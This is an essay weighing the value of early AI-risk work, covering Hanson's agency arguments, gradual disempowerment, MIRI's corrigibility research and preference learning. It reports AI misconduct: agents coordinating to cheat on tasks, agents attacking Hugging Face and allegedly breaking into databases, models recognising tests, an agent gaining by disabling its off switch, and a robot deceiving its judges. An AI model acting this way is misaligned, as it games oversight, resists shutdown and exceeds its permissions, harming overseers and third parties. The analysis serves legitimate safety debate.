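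Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisy, when agents are hard to replace, and when they can coordinate easily. They have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses in those models are only modest. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers to run the kingdom, and he thought it far from obvious that the child would do better with stupid ones.

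Two researchers later searched this literature and consulted several specialists in contract theory. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts will enforce the contract and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The second assumption rules out the case that worries many AI researchers, where an AI does something nobody had considered. Hanson replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so if this caused large failures, economists would have had good reason to model it. He had claimed only that people who think AI is radically different should have to show why.

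Economists' models don't support the idea that intelligence alone makes agents dangerous, but they provide little evidence about a very large gap in intelligence between agent and principal. Child monarchs are a better test, because historians could compare how often advisers deposed child rulers and adult ones. If the rates were similar, the gap in wisdom would look less dangerous. Even then, a child monarch grows up and rival nobles can restrain a bad adviser in the meantime, whereas people wouldn't catch up with superintelligent AI in the same way.

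Christiano answered that he hadn't predicted unusually large agency failures. On his account, AIs could earn ordinary rents, slowly build up influence, and do the main damage later when they used it. Hanson told AI Impacts that this baffled him, because he had thought agency was the whole point of Christiano's post. He took Christiano's worry to be about redistribution of wealth, which any large social change can cause, and he didn't see why AI would cause it more suddenly or need earlier effort. His objection on timing holds unless people have to start solving the agency problem before they know what the agents are like. Without that need, even an exceptionally severe agency problem would show only that the stakes were high.

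### Giving up control one step at a time

The missing reason may be the risk of gradual disempowerment. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued for this risk in 2025, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* summarises their argument. Governments, economies and cultures have always depended on human participation. If AI makes that participation unnecessary, people may voluntarily hand over one function after another to more competent systems. Each step might look sensible, but together the steps would erode human influence. No AI would have to rebel, and competition might keep the process going even if it made people worse off.

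This matters for Hanson's account of how society controls organisations. A government that needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers has a strong reason to keep them reasonably content. A firm has to offer workers something better than its rivals do. If machines do the fighting, administration and production, people can still vote or complain, but they can no longer threaten to withdraw work that anyone needs. Courts and elections might survive for a while but matter less each year. Their past control of organisations made of people would then be weak evidence that they will control organisations made of AIs.

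Hanson could reply that people can see a gradual process happening and correct it as they go. Machines have taken over most farm work without leaving the descendants of farm workers powerless. But those descendants found other work that society needed, and the argument concerns a future in which people might not find such work.

Gradually handing roles from people to AI could be an early choice point, because people may lose the power to reverse the process before they see serious harm from it. The process is hard to influence, since a country that keeps people in expensive roles may fall behind one that doesn't, and it is unclear which roles matter most. A modest early measure would be to keep the handovers reversible, for example by making sure that enough people can still run an important service without AI. This follows Collingridge's advice and doesn't require predicting exactly how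 the process would go wrong.

Hanson has a general answer to Dai's related worry about human values. Every generation has had to accept that it could not control later ones and that their values would differ from its own. Our values already differ greatly from those of our distant ancestors, and he sees nothing in human nature that would stop them from drifting arbitrarily far. The first AIs will at least fit into our world and serve our purposes. He argued in 2022 that anyone who fears drift should try to slow social change in general instead of concentrating on AI. He thought the problem of keeping one generation in charge of all later ones was very hard and "not obviously worth solving".

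Hanson is right that values drifted between generations before AI, but AI may change the problem in two ways. First, it may speed up the drift. If a century of change happens in a decade, people will live through about four generations' worth of it with little time to object or adapt. Second, AI might stop the drift and lock values in. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could copy an AI's values unchanged and so secure permanently loyal supporters. Children revise their parents' beliefs, which has let societies correct some terrible mistakes, but an AI built to preserve its values might never revise them. Hanson's comparison with earlier generations is some comfort about drift, but it doesn't address lock-in. If lock-in is possible, the choice of which values to give AI, and whether people can change them later, may be among the most important early choice points.

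### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reach conclusions close to Hanson's through a different argument. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that people can and should remain in control of it and that its effects will take decades to arrive, not that it is trivial.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing new AI methods, building useful products and adopting them, and argues that each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One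 of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant that someone had already spotted the illness.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this slowness also protects people from misaligned AI. An organisation won't trust a system with important decisions until it has done well on minor ones. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it tries to steal them, its owner will shut it down and redesign it. Failures should therefore appear while they are still small, as Hanson expects. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help people detect it.

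"AI as Normal Technology" still calls for a good deal of work before any disaster. It favours resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes, which takes preparation to build. Many of the measures it recommends would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology, including stronger democratic institutions, more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, and protection for whistleblowers. It also supports wide access to AI and open models, but admits that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so governments should be ready to change course.

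Kapoor and Narayanan oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Doing so might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave society relying on a single line of defence. If someone then stole a model or found a cheap way to train one, people would be unprepared. In May 2026 they extended the argument to emergency government powers in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because bomb-makers need enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. If restrictions can delay the danger by only a few months, they say, it is urgent to use that time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids against hackers and to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

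History gives them some support. Programs that find software flaws far faster than people can have been freely available for years, and defenders turned them into standard tools. The US government once tried to restrict encryption, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping. They acknowledge that these transitions were not painless. At one point teenagers could knock major websites offline, and earlier government action might have reduced the damage. They also admit that governments are bad at building resilience, which is much harder than issuing an executive order aimed at a few companies because it needs money, legislation and many agencies working together.

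Slow adoption limits AI's effect on jobs, but Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the same essay that it doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. The harm from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on whether the defenders have prepared.

Their critics dispute more basic claims. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress faces strict speed limits, and that people can rely on controlling AI without aligning it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI a continuation of earlier technologies. That is a fair objection to the inference, since we would expect a slow start from both a normal technology and gradual disempowerment.

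The events of 2026 count against one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's framework, the claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment and that the speed of progress inside laboratories therefore matters less. OpenAI was running its agents internally when they attacked Hugging Face. The attack did not depend on customers adopting the agents, and no organisation had moved them from minor tasks to major ones. If a model can recognise tests, its good behaviour on small tasks is also weaker evidence that it will behave well on large ones. However, AISI responded to its own incident with tighter internet access and live monitoring, which is the kind of ordinary engineering that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

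In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan also said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, partly because he thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Four months later METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That isn't yet a discontinuity, and faster research doesn't have to mean faster adoption. But people now need to check whether Narayanan's condition holds, and they can't easily do so. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, apparently because it might help competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor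 already want developers to be more open, whichever view of AI is right. Rules giving independent experts access to such evidence would help both those who plan to wait and those who think waiting is dangerous, and governments would need to pass them before the evidence became alarming.

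## What early work on AI risk achieved

When Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that it was too soon for a large effort on AI risk, a small group of people had already worked on the subject for most of two decades. Some did abstract theory, some studied the learning systems of the day, and others wrote books and recruited colleagues. Their record is a test of early leverage, but the result is hard to judge. To pass, the work must have brought about something that would otherwise have happened too late or not at all, and it must have done more good than the same effort would have done a few years later.

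### Theory without a machine

MIRI (2024) describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. After looking into the question, Yudkowsky concluded that he had been completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and clear reasoning. In 2013 it began working on agent foundations, the study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, whatever it is built from.

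*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and three colleagues, is an example of this work. Suppose an agent expects to score 10 for finishing its task and 0 if someone switches it off. It gains by disabling the switch. If its designers instead give it 12 for being switched off, it gains by pressing the switch itself. If they make the two scores equal, it has no preference between the outcomes, but it also has no reason to put effort into keeping the switch working. Soares and his colleagues found faults in several fixes of this kind and left the problem open. They had stated the problem precisely years before AI agents were capable enough for it to matter in practice, which is about as much as early theory could do without such agents to study.

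In 2017 MIRI began a more ambitious programme, most of it secret. It wanted to find a way of building AI that would be easier to align than gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern AI. Gradient descent adjusts a network's numbers little by little to reduce its errors. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares couldn't tell whether the team, the theory or the difficulty of the subject was to blame. He and Yudkowsky gave up partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might come. MIRI as a whole spent about $7.4 million in 2020.

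MIRI's general verdict in 2024 was that the field had made little progress relative to what was required, "including at MIRI". That is a severe standard, because MIRI expects smarter-than-human AI to cause human extinction by default, and a field could learn a great deal and still be unable to prevent that. MIRI acted on its verdict and parted ways with its agent foundations team that year. In a discussion of the newsletter that announced this (MIRI, 2024), an employee explained that the leaders lacked "enough aggregate hope" in the research to keep supporting it, though the employee still thought it better that the research existed. Another reader had at first thought the decision really bad, because the theory might prove critical if AI could soon help people develop it further. The researchers then struggled to find a new institutional home, and a network set up for several of them got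 rather little money.

A different employee, speaking personally in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. This praise and the harsher verdict can both be right. The theorists gave later researchers a vocabulary, but it's hard to point to a system that is safer because of their results. Other people probably wouldn't have done the work, because few academics in 2013 had any reason to worry about how to switch off machines that didn't exist.

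### Learning from human preferences

By contrast, work on real learning systems produced results that are in products more than a billion people use, and other people would probably have produced something similar.

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagined a cleaning robot and asked how it could go wrong. It might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or cover its own cameras so that it saw no mess. It might need more supervision than anyone has time to give. It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or use habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Each is an example of a general problem that researchers could study in the systems of the time. The paper gave ordinary machine-learning researchers safety problems they could work on without first accepting arguments about superintelligence.

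The following year Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for one of these problems, the shortage of human supervision. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to give each clip a score R that would explain the person's choices, using the rule

P(person prefers A to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

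If A scores 2 points more than B, the rule implies that the person will prefer A about 88 percent of the time. The agent then practises against the learned scores while the person keeps judging new clips. About 900 judgements, which took less than an hour of someone's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement nobody knew how to describe in a formula.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method, which became a standard part of training language models.

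It is much less clear whether this reduced risk. The method taught models to follow instructions and to refuse some dangerous requests, which models do badly without such training. It also made them far more attractive to customers, which drew money into the race to build stronger ones. Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay, arguing that it had not sped AI up by much because companies had other ways of making models useful, and that researchers could hardly study the harder alignment problems before dealing with the simple ones. But if companies had good substitutes for the method, the early research also did little to make models better behaved.

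Other researchers had trained simple agents from human preferences since at least 2011, and any company selling a chatbot would have wanted it to follow instructions. The safety researchers probably brought the method forward by a few years at most. People disagree about how far this applies to alignment research in general. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* gave the post a roughly 30 percent chance of being right about how much outsiders contribute. The commenter thought that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people pursuing other goals will seldom solve its core problems.

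The 2017 work also supports Hanson on one point. It succeeded because it dealt with existing systems, and a person could see within an hour whether the robot had done a backflip. AI Impacts lists features that distinguish early efforts on a danger from most successful efforts, including a lack of feedback and a solution that is useful only for the predicted problem. MIRI's theory had both of these handicaps, while preference learning had neither. The drawback is that when a solution is useful for other things, other people also have a reason to find it.

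### Books and new fields

William MacAskill attended the seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had found them frustrating and "pie-in-the-sky" and expected them to have little effect. He now thinks he was wrong, because the book has enormously influenced the present debate, and most participants don't know where the ideas come from. The success of this early work is one of his reasons for studying other neglected problems that advanced AI may bring.

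MacAskill also changed his mind about how to predict. In 2017 he was sceptical that the present could be an especially important time, because most times aren't. He has since informally compared that kind of reasoning with detailed arguments about how particular trends work. He thinks the detailed arguments did better on Covid, solar power and AI, though he says he wishes he had kept a formal score. People who took AI seriously around 2014 appear to have been right about its importance, at a time when most computer scientists weren't expecting anything like it.

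People could be right about the importance of AI without reducing its risk. The ideas spread among students and donors long before they had much effect on governments. MIRI's leaders were surprised in 2023 by how receptive the public and policymakers were, which they credit to developments such as the release of ChatGPT. Yudkowsky's essay for TIME that year was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Hanson would have predicted that people would listen once they could see the technology. Films about murderous computers had also been popular since the 1960s, so the public would have had some notion of the danger without Bostrom.

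Early work on AI risk probably helped most by preparing people to work on the problem. By the time governments wanted AI governance researchers, the field that Allan Dafoe helped to found had already trained some. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute within a year of ChatGPT's release. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on learning from human preferences at OpenAI, went on to lead the institute's research. Without the field, Britain might still have founded an institute, but it would have had fewer people to hire who already knew the subject. Toby Ord gives a similar example in his essay for Forethought. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. He now meets many people working on the largest risks who say the book inspired them.

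These are decent reasons to think that recruiting was worthwhile, but they don't show how much safer it made anyone. Strong demand for governance experts shows that governments want advice, but they may ignore it.

### Did the warnings start the race?

The most serious criticism of early work on AI risk is that it helped create the companies now building AI. TIME describes Yudkowsky as having spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI could kill everyone. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that he helped introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder. It also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI.

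Sam Altman had evidently absorbed the warnings. In blog posts from 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book. A few months later, he helped found OpenAI to build such intelligence.

The founders reasoned that if such a system was coming, it should not belong to one owner. In an early interview quoted in Elektor's *OpenAI*, Altman said AI should strengthen individuals and be open to all, instead of being one entity "a million times more powerful than any human". Elon Musk wanted to offset Google's dominance. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he told the editor of *The Economist* in July that his support for OpenAI had ended up accelerating the race, especially after a group left to found Anthropic. That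 group included Amodei and Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Some people in the field accept part of this criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked respondents what mistakes the movement had made. Common answers were that it had fed a race by supporting the leading AGI companies and that it had relied too much on theoretical argument. Answers varied a good deal, though, and there was no consensus.

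It is unclear how much of the race would have happened anyway. Altman told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him about it. If he is right, the few people who took AGI seriously may have strongly affected when anyone tried to build it. But neural networks were already improving fast. In 2012, a program called AlexNet showed how well they could recognise images, and in 2017 researchers at Google, without OpenAI's help, invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Somebody would eventually have noticed that larger models work better.

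Founders' accounts of their own motives also deserve some suspicion, because fear for humanity is a more flattering reason to start an AI company than ambition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer said that, looking back, he saw "an incredibly ambitious young man" positioning himself to build a transformative technology. Musk is a rival of OpenAI and has sued it, so he has his own reasons for describing its founding as he does. Still, Altman wrote his blog posts before OpenAI succeeded, and they are hard to explain unless the early writers had some influence on him.

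The early writers didn't necessarily recommend what OpenAI's founders did. In the month OpenAI launched, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) argued against the idea that the main danger was a bad person controlling superintelligence. It said that if anybody at all could control the first one, that would already be far more than people had a right to expect. So the founders took from the literature that AI would be immensely powerful and paid less attention to its claim that nobody knew how to control it. Hanson feared that people would stop listening to early warnings, but he didn't mention another drawback, which is that writers can't choose which half of an argument their readers will act on.

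evalu, in *evalu's Shortform*, offers a more favourable comparison. Without Yudkowsky and the other early writers, people would still have taken up AI safety, but it might have become a movement that repeated catchy slogans, avoided conflict with its allies and was too panicked to think carefully. A world without the warnings might also have reached the same technology a little later, with companies that had never discussed the danger. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it, and OpenAI's record in 2026 is a poor advertisement for founders who had.

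A rough calculation shows how much early work must have reduced the risk to make up for speeding up AI. Suppose safety research removes a fraction s of the remaining risk each year, and early concern brought AI forward by d years. The lost research time multiplies the risk by 1/(1 − s)^d. To break even, the early work must have cut the risk by a fraction 1 − (1 − s)^d in some other way.

| AI came sooner by | Research removes 2% a year | 10% a year | 30% a year |
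|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| One year | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Three years | 6% | 27% | 66% |

If early concern left one year less for research, and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, then the early work had to remove more than a tenth of the risk to do more good than harm. Two decades of work could have achieved that, but not easily.

It also matters which year researchers lost. If the sequence of systems began a year sooner but ran at the same pace, they lost a year in which they had no such systems to study. On Hanson's view, that year was worth little, so it belongs in the left-hand column. If competition between companies shortened the last few years before AGI, researchers lost time when their work would have been most productive. The charge that OpenAI and Anthropic intensified the race is therefore more damaging than the charge that they started it early.

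### Ord's advice, twelve years on

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord advised spending a decade building before doing most specific research. In 2026 a curator on the Effective Altruism Forum drew readers' attention back to the essay and asked whether the movement had divided its resources correctly, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise, and the size and cohesion of the community.

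The three replies were short and all leaned towards Ord, though three comments from forum readers are not a representative sample. One reader was reluctant to question what looked like a success, but thought the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand. This reader also thought the movement had several times taken people and money away from things that were helping it grow. Another wanted more investment in community growth, and pointed to the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers instead of highly paid ones. A third thought that people who expect AI soon had too much influence on the discussion.

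MIRI's history gives some support to the same conclusion. It moved from community building to technical research in 2013, about when Ord was recommending the reverse, and ten years later it made policy and communications its priorities. One reader of its newsletter wondered what would have happened if MIRI had kept its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which could have given it considerable leverage for advocacy. General influence was still useful after MIRI lost hope in the research. But Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed with the change. She argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength over the medium and long term, and that officials needed technical evidence more than philosophical argument.

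Course setting had one striking success, when Yudkowsky changed his mind around 2003 about trying to speed up AI. If his institute had kept trying, it would have been harmful by its own later standards, and the correction took only one person's thought. The episode is also a warning about growth, because the institute would have been much harder to redirect if it had recruited a thousand enthusiasts in its first three years.

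The movement's growth produced general-purpose resources, as Ord hoped, but some didn't last. The movement lost the FTX fortune in 2022. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky joined its board, partly to influence its approach to safety. He left in 2021. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but Altman returned within a week. Money and a board seat had less influence than the loyalty of employees and investors to Altman, which fits Cook and Corlouer's guess that half of any influence disappears in under three years.

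Preference learning looks like the main exception to Ord's advice, because it was specific research done in the decade he set aside for growth. If everyone had strictly followed his advice, safety researchers might have had no part in developing the training method that made ChatGPT work. Whether that would have been a loss depends on whether the method reduced risk, which is still unsettled.

We can't yet judge Ord's timetable. His current median forecast for transformative AI is only a year before the period in which he had expected most of the risk. If he is right, a decade of growth left plenty of time for direct work. If the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, that decade of growth left about three years, and MIRI's slow theoretical programme started too late instead of too early.

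### Without a comparison world

We can't observe how 2000 to 2020 would have gone without the people who worried about AI. Most of the judgements about that period also come from participants, who have reasons to favour a particular view of it. MacAskill is explaining why he now does similar foundational work. Ord is encouraging people to start slow projects. MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and the case for a halt is stronger if technical research has failed. They may all be sincere, and MIRI's verdict is more credible because it is partly an admission of its own failure.

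Comparing AI companies whose founders had read the early literature with companies whose founders had not would not cleanly measure its influence. The companies hire each other's staff, copy each other's methods and face the same competitors, so any influence will have spread to both groups. Differences between them may also reflect the founders' characters and motives. There is better evidence on small questions, such as who first published a method or where an institute found its staff, than on whether the early work raised or lowered the risk.

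On a fair reading, early work on AI risk clearly changed who was available and what they talked about, probably brought some techniques forward by a few years, and may also have sped up AI development. Nobody knows how large that last effect was, if it occurred at all, so we can't calculate the net effect. The same uncertainty should limit confidence that waiting would have been better. Critics also can't consistently claim both that the early work achieved nothing and that it started the AI race.

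### What the head start left unsolved

The 2016 paper raised two concerns about its robot that have real counterparts ten years later. The first was that the robot would cheat its own scoring system, and in 2026 agents at OpenAI coordinated to cheat on their tasks. The second was that it would damage things outside its task. In November 2026 four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies over a series of incidents of this kind. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI did not discover its agents' July attack until days after it happened. It also alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts, and filed a false report with the Philadelphia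 police. These claims come from one side of the lawsuit and rest largely on press reports.

Researchers had named the problems a decade ahead but had not learned to prevent them reliably, partly because people can know a fault exists without knowing how to fix it, as Steven Byrnes pointed out, and partly because the systems changed so much. In 2024, MIRI's minimum request to governments was for an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field if governments later decide to. This would keep that choice open while the argument continues, but it is much less than the solution the institute had hoped to find.

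Supervision may be the hardest of the 2016 problems. In OpenAI's 2017 work on learning from human preferences, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp a ball. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera so that it only seemed to be holding the ball, and the people judging the clips rewarded it. OpenAI fixed this by adding visual cues to show how far away things were. There is no such simple fix when a person has to judge a program that took an AI the equivalent of months to write, and training on that person's approval will still reward work that only looks right.
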